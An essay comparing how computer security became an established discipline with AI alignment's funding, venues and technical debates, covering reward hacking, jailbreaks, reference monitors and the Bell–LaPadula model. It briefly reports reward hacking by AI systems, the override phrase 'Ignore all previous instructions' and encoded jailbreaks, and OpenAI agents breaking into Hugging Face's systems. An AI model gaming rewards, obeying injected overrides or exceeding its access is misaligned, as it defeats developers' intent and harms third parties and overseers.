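# What AI alignment can learn from how computer security became an established discipline

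## What an established discipline is, and what is being compared

Computer security is the study and practice of keeping computer systems working as intended when someone is trying to subvert them. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Computer security began as a concern of the American military in the 1960s and is now an ordinary part of computer science, with its own grants, conferences, degrees, certificates and company departments. Alignment is younger and has only some of these. Alignment researchers have looked to computer security for advice on building safe systems, but they can also learn from it how a small group of worried specialists becomes a profession.

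A plain failure of computer security happened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. Allan Scherr, a doctoral student, was allowed about four hours of computer time per semester and needed far more. He told the story in IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011). The system kept every user's password in one file, and a user could have a file printed by handing in a punched card with an account number and the file's name. Scherr handed in a card for the password file late one Friday night and collected the printout early the next morning. With the passwords, he could get back into the operating system and reset his recorded usage to zero whenever he liked.

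An alignment failure can happen without an attacker. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners, by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, when a system does well on the measure its developers chose but doesn't do what they wanted. More advanced systems do this too. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) points to a case in which one of OpenAI's most capable models did it while carrying out a task on its own.

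### Time-sharing

Scherr's trick was worth trying because many people shared his computer. Earlier machines ran programs in batches, one after another, and users handed in punched cards and came back hours later for the output. Time-sharing, which MIT did much to develop around 1960, gave each user a short slice of the processor's time in turn, so quickly that each seemed to have the machine to themselves. By 1963, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), MIT's system could serve 24 people at once over telephone lines. Time-sharing was attractive because it was efficient, above all because users could correct a program while it ran.

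The arrangement put several users' programs and data in the computer's main memory simultaneously. A supervisor program, now called an operating system, had to keep them apart. At MIT, the supervisor had its own bank of memory. A clock regularly interrupted the running user program and returned control to the supervisor, and a hardware limit marked the end of the memory each program could use. Protections of this kind existed mainly to stop one program from overwriting another, which is enough to prevent crashes but not to keep data secret. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, pointed out in 1967 that some memory protection then on the market blocked illegal writing but not illegal reading.

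Batch machines had a milder form of the problem. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, noted that one job could in principle read what an earlier job had left on a tape or disc, though few people had worried about it. With time-sharing, users sat at distant terminals, out of sight of the operators and each other, and data could leak even when nobody was trying to steal it. McIlroy (2018), in *Origin of the MOTD file?*, recalled two MIT administrators editing at the same time, one the password list and the other the greeting shown at login. The editing program gave both temporary copies the same name, and the next users to log in saw the passwords instead of the greeting.

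Universities could tolerate this. MacKenzie used a system at Edinburgh that, even in the late 1980s, accepted four-letter English words as passwords and never required users to change them. The armed services, however, wanted people with different clearances to share a computer without classified data reaching the wrong user. No machine on sale met this requirement, known as multilevel security.

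### Five signs of standing

A field can do good work for decades without any dean, funder or manufacturer being obliged to take it into account. Institutional standing creates that obligation, and five signs show that a field has it.

Stable funding comes first. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dated record of 323 events in the field, shows how unstable alignment's funding has been. It puts the foundation Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, but most of the increase was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. The FTX Future Fund, set up with money from a cryptocurrency exchange, gave an estimated $32 million in 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return their grants. Government funding has exceeded philanthropy since about 2023, so the field at least has more than one kind of sponsor.

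A field also needs venues, meaning conferences or journals whose papers count in university hiring and promotion. It needs credentials, meaning degrees, certificates, fellowships or publication records that outsiders accept as proof of competence, including employers who can't judge the work themselves. And it needs standards that bind people outside the field. For example, the American government's Orange Book of 1983 set criteria for judging secure computer products, which manufacturers had to meet to earn a rating.

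The last sign is acceptance by mainstream computer science, which is easy to misjudge because the mainstream can take over a field's best idea without the field gaining any standing. MacKenzie and Pottinger argue that security research became bound up with a central question in computer science, how anyone can know what a computer system will do. A less encouraging example from alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which grew out of safety research. The *Genealogy* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice and no longer being a safety topic.

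Headcount is not one of the signs of an established discipline. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, a broader category than alignment, up from 400 in 2022. But much of that growth could be reversed if one donor decided to stop funding the field.

The early milestones of computer security, as MacKenzie and Pottinger date them, were these:

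- 1967: Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the military, leads a public conference session on the security of shared computers.
- 1970: A task force under Ware delivers a classified report to the Defense Department.
- 1972: A second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, proposes a research programme to the Air Force.
- 1983: The Orange Book effectively takes its final form.

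The Morris worm, a program that spread itself across the early internet, followed in 1988. For alignment the *Genealogy* gives these dates, among many others:

- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- 2015: A conference in Puerto Rico produces an open letter, and Open Philanthropy becomes the field's first large donor.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and FTX collapses.
- 2023: Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.
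- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes, and OpenAI disbands its team for aligning superhuman systems.
- 2025: The British institute changes "Safety" in its name to "Security".

Alignment in 2026 is as old as computer security was in 1978 if we date alignment from 2015, or in 1988 if we date it from 2005. Both starting dates are conventions, so the exact figures matter little.

### The dispute over the security mindset

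People who compare the two fields usually make a technical claim, that alignment needs the "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will be attacked. The most disputed version comes from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit.

The dialogue opens with the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, and so has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has one chance in 10^2300 of causing trouble, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe. But an intelligent attacker who understands the program may well find one.

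Many programmers respond with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them. If they worry about the password file, they hide it, then encrypt it, then hide the key. Someone with the security mindset distrusts the assumption that nobody will read the file, and looks for a design that is safe even if someone does. The usual design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can use to check what a user types but not to recover the password. Scherr's printout would then have contained only hashes, which he couldn't have used to log in.

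In *Security Mindset* (2022), a security practitioner who writes as elspood draws on more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. One client's website had the same flaw every year: outsiders could insert code through a form. Each year the client wrote a more elaborate filter against the last attack, when it should have changed how the site handled text. Elspood infers that protections will be missing unless someone designs them in, and that a profession that still can't produce secure software should not expect advanced AI to be safe by default. The anecdotes are good evidence about software but only suggestive about AI.

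Williams-King and colleagues compare safety fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a finished language model to refuse harmful requests, to patching software one hole at a time. For 22 months, the words "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models. Harmful requests also got through when users wrote them in another language or in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The paper finds a precedent in programming languages such as C, where attackers exploit bugs to make a computer treat data as instructions. Decades of patches have not ended these attacks. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct or to use a language that rules the errors out. A language model has a similar weakness because it receives its developer's instructions and its user's text as one string. This is the most convincing part of the technical comparison because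 the attackers are real people and the break-ins are on record.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training a model to have good values is a different kind of problem from computer security. His first reason is that machine learning is a strange domain where intuitions borrowed from other fields fail. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or opens a hole, whereas neural networks tolerate crude changes and tend to improve when developers simply make them bigger. His second reason is that training has no adversary. A security defence that stops 99% of novel attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope considers a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time close to a full solution, because the training process does not adapt to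 defeat the method. He concedes that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he denies that the future possibility of such an AI makes present work adversarial.

Pope's first reason doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a network can tolerate rough changes to its parts and still fail on a well-chosen input, as the jailbreaks show. The argument about adversaries is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky partly answers it in his dialogue by locating the danger in optimisation, meaning any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes, with or without malice. The CoastRunners boat learned to exploit a flaw in its scoring through training, with no adversary involved. Pope's advice in such cases is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, but he admits that this is not easy when the reward is itself a learned function whose exact shape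 its makers don't know. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how often training will find such flaws in a capable model's values and how much harm each would do, and neither text includes measurements of either.

### What survives if Pope is right

The institutional comparison concerns how a field acquires money, venues, credentials and authority over others, and most of it does not depend on which side of this argument is right. Sponsors influence which problems researchers study, and hiring committees count papers, whether or not the problems involve an attacker. The best predictor of software defects that elspood found was how far an organisation's leaders supported security with incentives; one employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security report without fixing the flaw. That is one practitioner's impression, but it does not require machine learning to resemble cryptography.

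Some institutional lessons do depend on attackers. In computer security, attackers caused failures that were hard to deny, and they gave customers a reason to pay for protection. They also helped settle arguments about quality, since a team that breaks into a supposedly secure system shows that it is insecure. If Pope is right, training values will produce fewer such demonstrations, so alignment could not rely on incidents to attract funding or on staged break-ins to separate good work from bad. Bounties for reporting flaws would carry over to jailbreaks, but less clearly to anything else. The same is true of rules that keep a flaw secret until its owner has fixed it, because secrecy is useful only when someone might exploit the flaw.

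### One case, told by its survivors

The history of computer security can show one way a field became established and how each step worked, but not which steps were necessary, because we can't observe how the field would have developed in the 1970s without the Air Force. Looking only at a field that survived also leaves out those that found a generous sponsor and then died out, some of which may have taken all the same steps.

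Much of the testimony comes from participants. Jeffrey Yost, a historian at the Charles Babbage Institute in Minnesota, wrote on a historians' mailing list that very little research on the history of computer security had appeared (SIGCIS, *computer security history*, 2012). His institute then published 31 oral histories with money from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. Yost (2016), in *Computer Security, Part 2*, thanks two officers of the foundation's own security research programme for supporting the project. The interviews are valuable, but they are mostly with people whose careers in the field went well.

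Participants can also misremember dates. Scherr dated his theft to the spring of 1962, but he recalled protecting himself by sending the passwords to the official who oversaw Project MAC, which started in 1963, and by sharing his method with a student who arrived in 1964. Documents can change accounts of larger events, such as the field's origin, which practitioners and historians have long placed in Ware's 1967 session and 1970 report. *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (Misa, 2016) draws on declassified records to describe two earlier time-sharing systems, one of them the NSA's own, that had faced the multilevel problem. Ware's session and report were therefore partly the point at which a secret discussion became public.

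The story is also mostly American. MacKenzie and Pottinger say that much of it remains classified and that they leave Europe and banking in the background. Banking is the more serious gap. Banks had money to protect and no Defense Department to pay for the research. If they reached adequate security another way, the military route would look much less necessary than it does now.

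## How military money created a research field

Willis Ware opened a session on security at the 1967 Spring Joint Computer Conference, one of the main meetings of the American computing profession. He then introduced Bernard Peters of the NSA, whose employees rarely spoke in public under the agency's name. As MacKenzie and Pottinger recount, Peters told designers to treat every user's program as hostile. He said that someone in authority would have to approve an operating system before it could hold secrets, so its makers had to be able to demonstrate that it was secure. He advised them to confine the critical code to a few units small enough to test thoroughly. Peters expected a properly designed system to cost at most about 10% more than a barely adequate one.

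The Defense Department faced the problem in practice that same year, when a large contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on a mainframe it was using for a classified aircraft project. The department found it had no policy on this. In October the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded the department's more exploratory research, organised a task force under Ware, with members from the NSA, the CIA, contractors and universities.

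Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, proposed that the computer keep a security level for every user, terminal and file, so that it could refuse to let a user with a Secret clearance read a Top Secret file. The rule was simple, but Ware's task force did not think anyone could yet enforce it. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, considers two of the task force's findings especially influential. The first was that the technology of the late 1960s could not protect classified data on a computer that people without clearances also used. The second was that ordinary commercial products were unlikely to help, because their designers had not included security controls.

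Ware (2000), in *Historical Document Up on RAND Site*, says the report launched computer security within the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere because so many people received it, but MacKenzie and Pottinger found no sign of an immediate response. Both may be right, since the department kept the report classified for nine years and it could circulate widely only among people with clearances. Those people learned that they couldn't have the computers they wanted, but they didn't learn what to do about it.

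### A customer with an unmet need

Some Air Force users insisted on processing classified data on computers that people without clearance for that data also used or programmed. The Military Airlift Command's cargo and passenger service was mostly unclassified, but it occasionally had to keep a mission secret while using the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted to plan such missions on its new mainframes without shutting out staff who had no clearances. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data.

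One candidate was ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off, had already built with ARPA money to handle labelled classified data. An Air Force review in 1969 judged it too risky and too limited, and the project wound down.

The job of finding something better went to Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who did not want it. In *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (2012), he told Yost that he had arrived at MIT as a doctoral student interested in security, but his professors warned him that it was a good topic for people who wanted to be students forever, because it had no answer. He wrote his thesis on something else. In 1971 he reported to the Electronic Systems Division, which developed new computer systems for the Air Force, expecting to work on management software. His superiors instead gave him the Pentagon's problem, which he considered unsolvable.

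A colonel above Schell pressed for expert opinion to back the work, so Schell assembled a panel. Ted Glaser, a computer architect turned professor, chaired it, and James Anderson, a consultant who had served on Ware's task force, wrote the report. Other members came from the NSA, two contractors, and MITRE, a non-profit that advised the division. According to Lipner, who sat on the panel for MITRE, Schell's side recruited people from the intelligence agencies partly so that the results would carry the agencies' implied endorsement. Schell remembered the whole exercise costing a couple of hundred thousand dollars.

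### The reference monitor

The panel's plan in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) centered on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell holds the permitted actions, such as reading or writing.

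Suppose a programmer with a Secret clearance runs a program that tries to open a Top Secret file. The program can reach the disk only through the monitor. The monitor looks up the programmer's row and the file's column, finds no permission to read, and refuses. It does this whether the programmer is careless or a spy, and no matter who wrote the program.

The panel set three requirements:

- No program can tamper with the mechanism.
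- The mechanism checks every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson illustrated these requirements with GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the kind the Pentagon used. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read from a disk or print something, the operating system did the work on its behalf, mostly with the memory check switched off, so the check missed some accesses. If the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. It could not protect itself either, since several teams had already broken into it.

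The software part of a reference monitor is called a security kernel. In 1974 MITRE had an experimental kernel of only about 1,000 instructions working on a minicomputer. The panel hoped kernels would be small enough for researchers to prove them secure mathematically, and mathematical proof became the programme's chosen method.

The kernel was Schell's own idea. At a workshop in Princeton, some experts at first treated it like a proposal for perpetual motion, and others said he had merely described an operating system. The panel discussed several alternatives, including software that would recognise classified text by its content and much more thorough testing of ordinary programs. By Schell's account, the members accepted the kernel because they needed a plan and nobody had a better one. The Air Force therefore got a research programme even though the experts had not agreed that it would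 work.

### What the panel asked for

The panel wanted $8 million over six years to develop a prototype of a secure computer, with $7 million for the prototype itself and the rest for models, design and studies. Historians quote the $8 million figure, but Anderson also costed three related programmes, for equipment such as secure terminals, for interim repairs to existing systems and for longer-term research. The four programmes together came to about $29.5 million.

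The panel compared this with an estimated loss of $100 million a year, almost all of it spent on precautions and none of it damage from known espionage. The Air Force bought separate computers for separate levels of secrecy, ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, and paid for clearances for everyone who used a machine holding secrets.

The arithmetic was rough. The panel started from $342 million a year for computers and their staff, added $5 million for physical security, and estimated that precautions made the average system 40% more expensive. If the $347 million already includes that 40%, the same work would have cost about $248 million without precautions, a difference of $99 million. But in a footnote, the panel describes the 40% as a share of total spending, which would give $139 million. The 40% was itself a judgement about increases that ranged from 10% to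 more than 100%. I would not put much weight on the total, but it gave an officer a figure to compare with a request for $8 million.

Anderson also compared the ways of dealing with an insecure system:

| Option | Cost to the Air Force, per system | Estimated cost of breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuild parts of it | $1.5–2.5 million | At least $100,000 |
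| Redesign it from the start | About $10 million | Attack blocked |

The low opinion of repairs came from experience. After one successful break-in, the owners and manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years. The next team needed less than one person-week to break in.

### Why the second report drew money

Schell complained that the Ware report described the problems but offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". Anderson's panel went further, writing that the report might have done harm, because its criteria were necessary but not sufficient for security, so a manufacturer could have met them all and still sold an insecure machine.

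Unlike its predecessor, the Anderson report identified users who were waiting for a product, estimated what the delay cost them, and set out a schedule of work with a price on each item. The panel addressed the report to Schell, who had commissioned it, supplied its main idea and could sponsor research. Lipner says that the division had started several of the recommended projects before the report came out. Schell was already willing to act, and the report gave him the backing that his superiors had demanded. A field that wants to copy this needs a willing official as well as a plan.

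The panel criticized ARPA, the other obvious source of money. Anderson complained that the researchers it supported seemed to work on whatever interested them and had no coherent approach to the Air Force's problem. He may have been right, but the panel's own plan depended on two pieces of such research, neither of which began as part of an Air Force plan. ARPA had paid for Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT, which kept all information in units called segments and controlled access to them in hardware. Segments gave Schell something definite for a kernel to protect, and he told Yost that without Multics the problem would have remained hopeless. He took the idea of linking users and files through a table of permissions from a paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson.

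### The Air Force withdraws

Military funding produced results for four years. Researchers at MITRE and Case Western Reserve University wrote mathematical definitions of multilevel security. The Pentagon's data centre bought a Multics computer from Honeywell, with extra checks based on MITRE's definition. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, reports that the checks slowed the system by less than 1%, and Honeywell later sold them to other customers. According to the developers' website, Multicians, the Air Force work "came with money we needed", and many of the project's technical decisions brought in more people or funding.

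The largest effort, Project Guardian, was meant to rebuild Multics around a true security kernel. Schell pieced together its funding from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell. Some senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully supported the project. When the funding arrangements collapsed in 1976, the engineers stopped work early in the design stage, and nobody finished the kernel.

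In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to its whole programme on multilevel security, including Guardian. The programme was the largest of its kind in the Defense Department, and the shutdown was complete by September 1977. According to Schell, the completed work had cost $8 million and the rest would have cost about $10 million over four years.

His article opens with an imaginary KGB officer, who tells colleagues that the Americans have stopped work on the security kernel and will not fix their computers until they have verified examples of Soviet break-ins. According to Schell, officials had indeed asked for cases of enemy agents caught in the act. He thought this test unreasonable because a competent intruder would leave no evidence. He had served on "tiger teams", groups authorised to attack military computers to find weaknesses. On one IBM machine holding confidential purchasing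 information, his team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it, as MIT's had for Allan Scherr. On Multics, a team erased the record of its break-in from the log. It also planted a hidden entrance of fewer than ten instructions in Honeywell's master copy of the system. Honeywell could not find the entrance even after being told it was there and how it worked, and sent it to every customer.

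Schell had managed the programme, so he was not a neutral judge of its cancellation. The Air Force had spent $8 million, as much as the panel had requested for the prototype, but still had no prototype and would need to spend more than that again to finish one. Some of the money may have paid for work that the panel had budgeted separately, but a cautious official could still have had doubts. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the cancellation, because the Air Force also stopped parts of the programme that had funds available. Schell blamed a lack of responsibility. Staff offices could approve a computer's protections without answering for later leaks, so nobody's career depended on whether the protections worked.

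### Walker's rescue

Stephen Walker had moved from the NSA to ARPA, where he managed both the Arpanet, the network that preceded the internet, and research on computer security. He told Yost in *An Interview with Stephen Walker* (2012) that he moved in 1973, but Lipner dates the move to mid-1974. Walker had helped Schell fund Guardian and thought the security kernel was at least a plausible approach. When the Air Force pulled out, he made sure the research was still funded.

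By the late 1970s ARPA was paying for at least four attempts at a secure operating system, sometimes with partners. The System Development Corporation was adapting an IBM product, Ford Aerospace was building a secure system compatible with Unix, and a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was also working on Unix. Honeywell was finishing a small secure computer that had begun as part of Guardian. Walker's chronology in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* shows that the UCLA, Honeywell and IBM-based projects had all started by 1976. The rescue therefore largely kept existing projects going and let them grow, but it did not save the Multics kernel, the centrepiece of the Air Force's plan.

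ARPA could step in because its manager already knew the work and had paid for part of it. The NSA had been funding a separate design for a provably secure system since 1973, and several defence agencies joined ARPA in paying for the Ford project, each with its own use in mind. These sponsors all belonged to the Defense Department, so they were not very diverse, but there were enough of them for the work to survive one cancellation. In 1978 Walker moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he shifted the department's attention from building secure systems to evaluating those that companies sold.

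### Who pays for alignment

Alignment can evidently raise sums comparable to those that started computer security. In July 2026 its largest philanthropic sponsor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), granted $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. American consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold since 1972, so the $8 million that Anderson's panel wanted for its prototype would be about $64 million today. The Resolution grant is two and a half times that amount, and about two-thirds of the $236 million that all four of the panel's programmes would cost today.

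It is less clear how long this can continue. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that new AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned IPOs. It also covers giving to all causes, so it does not predict how much alignment will receive.

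Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth. The foundation Coefficient supports the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. OpenAI called in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient expects a wave of new donations if OpenAI's listing succeeds, though this doesn't imply that Redwood's investigators went easy on OpenAI.

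The AI companies also pay for alignment research directly, but they can withdraw as abruptly as the Air Force did, as OpenAI did when it disbanded its team. A fall in AI share prices could shrink company research budgets and donors' fortunes at the same time, so having both kinds of sponsor offers less protection than it seems to. By contrast, ARPA's budget did not fall when the Air Force cancelled its programme.

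Governments already outspend philanthropists on AI safety, and they are the sponsors least exposed to this risk. Britain's AI Security Institute supports outside researchers through a fund called the Alignment Project. The institute also works on other dangers, including criminal misuse of AI, so only part of its budget goes to alignment.

Alignment most obviously lacks an equivalent of the panel's $100 million figure, which counted what the Air Force was already paying to avoid the risk. Organisations bear similar costs when they have people check an AI agent's work or keep agents away from sensitive tasks altogether. The total of those costs would make a better case for funding than another estimate of the harm a misaligned AI might do, which is hard to defend to a budget office.

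This would work better for present systems than for future ones. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), an interviewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked Schell whether anyone had ever begun research on a security problem one or two decades before it became urgent, and suggested Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking data it has been trusted with. Lampson published on it in 1973, but MacKenzie and Pottinger say that defence specialists already knew of the leaks he described. The Air Force's programme is not a precedent either, because its users wanted secure computers at once. Research on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's has no customers with such an immediate need, so it probably needs a sponsor willing to fund it without them.

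### Should alignment want a military sponsor?

Schell's reply to the officials who trusted industry is also the best argument for state money in alignment. He wrote that companies did not have the same security problem as the armed forces. A business whose telephone line is tapped can go to court, but the military has to prevent the theft, "since we cannot sue the KGB". Similarly, an AI company has good commercial reasons to prevent failures that annoy its customers, and it can compensate them when it fails. It has much weaker reasons to spend heavily on preventing a disaster too large for it to pay for, and governments would have to deal with the consequences. Governments can also act as customers, because an army or a tax office that wants to use AI agents on sensitive work has to be able to trust them.

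One argument against military funding is that it could skew alignment research toward the military's needs. The Air Force paid for research on keeping secrets from people without clearances, and for several years much of computer security research focused on that problem. A military sponsor of alignment would probably want models that reliably obey their commanders. It might care less about when a model ought to refuse an order, or about protecting people outside the chain of command. Some researchers would also stay away. Schell recalled that there was "no love lost" between MIT and the military in the 1960s, even though ARPA was funding Multics there.

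I find the argument about the choice of problems more persuasive than the usual worry about secrecy. Military sponsorship did lead to secrecy for the Ware report, but the Air Force cleared the Anderson report for unlimited public release, even though it described weaknesses in computers the military was then using. Researchers can ask for public release before they accept the money. Bargaining over which problems a sponsor cares about is harder, and a second sponsor with different interests is better protection. For computer security, the second sponsor was ARPA, whose researchers had been free enough to build Multics before the Air Force knew it needed the system.

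## What formal methods gave the field

Roger Schell wanted a mathematical definition of security and a proof that a security kernel met it, so that an evaluator could check the proof instead of trying to guess every attack. This is an example of formal methods, in which computer scientists state a system's required properties mathematically and prove that the system has them. Schell did not want to judge a kernel by whether anyone had broken into it yet because, as MacKenzie and Pottinger report his reasoning, a tiger team that failed might only have lacked skill or imagination.

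The field adopted the definition by David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, two MITRE researchers whose work Schell's division funded. Their *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) gave "security" and "compromise" precise meanings, using basic concepts from general systems theory, which tried to describe systems of every kind in one mathematical language.

### The Bell–LaPadula model

The model divides a computer into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. A subject is a user or a program running on a user's behalf, and an object is typically a file. Every object has a level, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Every subject has a clearance and a current level, which can be lower than the clearance. Someone cleared for Secret can therefore log in as Unclassified to write a public notice.

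At any moment the system has a list of current accesses, each recording a subject, an object and what the subject may do with it. The system is in a secure state if every access on the list passes three tests:

- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
- **No writing down.** A subject may add to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's current level. If the subject also reads the object, the two levels must be equal.
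- **Permission.** The table of permissions allows this subject to use this object in this way.

The rule against reading up was already in Ware's report. The armed services had never needed an explicit rule against writing down for paper documents, because they trusted a cleared officer not to copy a secret into an unclassified memo. They could not trust every program the officer ran in the same way.

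Suppose a major with a Secret clearance keeps a list of targets in a Secret file. A contractor with no clearance gives her a useful program for sorting lists. It sorts them correctly, but hidden instructions also copy each list into an unclassified file of the contractor's, called SCRATCH. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of the Anderson panel, introduced the name Trojan horse for such a program. With only the rule against reading up, the theft goes like this:

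1. The major logs in at Secret and runs the program, which becomes a subject at the Secret level.
2. The program asks to read the target list. The levels match, so the system agrees.
3. The program asks to add text to SCRATCH. The system agrees again, because the rule covers only reading.
4. The contractor opens SCRATCH, an unclassified file, and reads the targets.

Nobody has read anything above their own level. The permission table doesn't stop the write, since the contractor owns SCRATCH and can give the major permission to write to it. The rule against writing down blocks the write at step 3 because SCRATCH is below Secret, so nobody has to work out whether the program is malicious.

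ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system the Air Force had turned down, handled the same danger by relabelling files. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that he wrote a mathematical version of the system's rules in 1967. Each new file took on the highest level of anything the user had opened in that session, and only people with access to all those files could open the new one. Users at the Pentagon therefore kept creating files their colleagues could not open.

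The three tests apply to a single moment, but a working computer passes through an enormous number of states. Under Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem, a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every change of state grants only new access that passes the tests and withdraws any old access that would now fail them. The proof is by induction. If the previous state was secure, the next one can be insecure only if the change added a bad access or kept one that had become bad, and the theorem's conditions exclude both.

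Designers could therefore check each kind of change once, without tracing every possible history of the machine. MITRE's experimental kernel had only about 20 subroutines, so the checking looked manageable. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that such a kernel design was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

### What the model left out

The rule against writing down caused trouble as soon as engineers applied it to ordinary equipment. A print spooler is a program that puts users' documents in a queue for the printer. To handle Top Secret documents, it has to run at Top Secret, but then it can't put a Secret document in the Secret queue, because that would be writing down. Rather than build a separate printing system for every level, the designers exempted the spooler from the rule, along with backup programs and others, and called the exempt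 programs trusted subjects. Someone then had to prove that none of these programs would leak information, even under attack. In SCOMP, a secure computer built by Honeywell, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted programs outside it had another 10,000 or so.

Covert channels, which pass information in ways the model does not represent, were a worse problem. The major's Trojan horse can no longer write to SCRATCH, but it can still read it, since reading down is allowed. Most shared systems prevent anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. The Trojan horse can therefore open SCRATCH to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The contractor's program tries to write to the file once a second and records whether the system refuses, and every access passes the three tests. At one bit a second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes.

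Programs can also signal through timing, for example by keeping the processor busy until an agreed moment on the system clock. Engineers could block some of these channels by giving each user a separate simulated copy of the shared resource, but this often slowed the machine badly. In 1976 three theorists proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible protection system, whether it is safe. Proofs for particular systems remained possible, but the projects of the 1970s could not remove every channel in practice. The team building a secure version of an IBM operating system settled for reducing covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

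A kernel following the model was safe only against leaks through the subjects and objects in the model, but Schell's audience had heard that it would be safe against any program. Bell and LaPadula had raised the problems of trusted subjects and covert channels, so the overconfidence came more from how others used their result than from the mathematics.

### System Z

John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory criticized Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure state in his 1985 paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. He reversed the rule against writing down, so that subjects could copy secrets into unclassified files or, in his example, into the *Washington Post*. He then proved the same theorem for the reversed rule by the same steps. The theorem depends only on induction, so it holds for almost any definition of a secure state and provides no evidence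 that a particular definition is a good one.

Two years later, *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) described an imaginary computer called System Z. When a user asks for a file, System Z lowers every user and every file to the lowest security level, records the permission in the table and opens the file. The new state passes all three tests, because no user can read a file above their own level when everything is at the same level. Every state System Z enters this way therefore counts as secure, even though any user can read any file.

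Some defenders replied that the model implicitly included a "tranquility principle", under which levels do not change while files are in use. McLean answered that the principle was missing from the standard 1976 version and that one of that version's example rules broke it. A system that never allowed a level to change would also be too rigid to use.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, rejected McLean's criticism altogether. He argued that he and LaPadula had built a model in the physicist's sense, a simplification that captured three desirable properties and was not meant to capture the rest. A designer who disliked System Z's behaviour could add a rule against it. In Bell's view, McLean had shown only that two definitions of security differed, just as textbooks differ over whether 4 and 6 have one greatest common divisor, 2, or two, 2 and −2.

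Bell also argued that some users would want a mass downgrade. He imagined soldiers near the front line who must destroy the secrets on a computer they are carrying before the enemy captures it. The machine overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as unclassified.

MacKenzie and Pottinger call the significance of System Z controversial and do not take a side. Bell is right that a careful designer would notice System Z and forbid it, and his model was still useful for finding particular mistakes. But his own example strengthens McLean's case. The soldiers' computer is safe because it erases the files before relabelling them, and Bell says the model does not show the erasure. A machine that skipped the erasure would look identical in the model but would let the enemy read every file. Whether a mass downgrade is harmless or disastrous therefore depends on a fact outside the proof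 that someone has to know to check.

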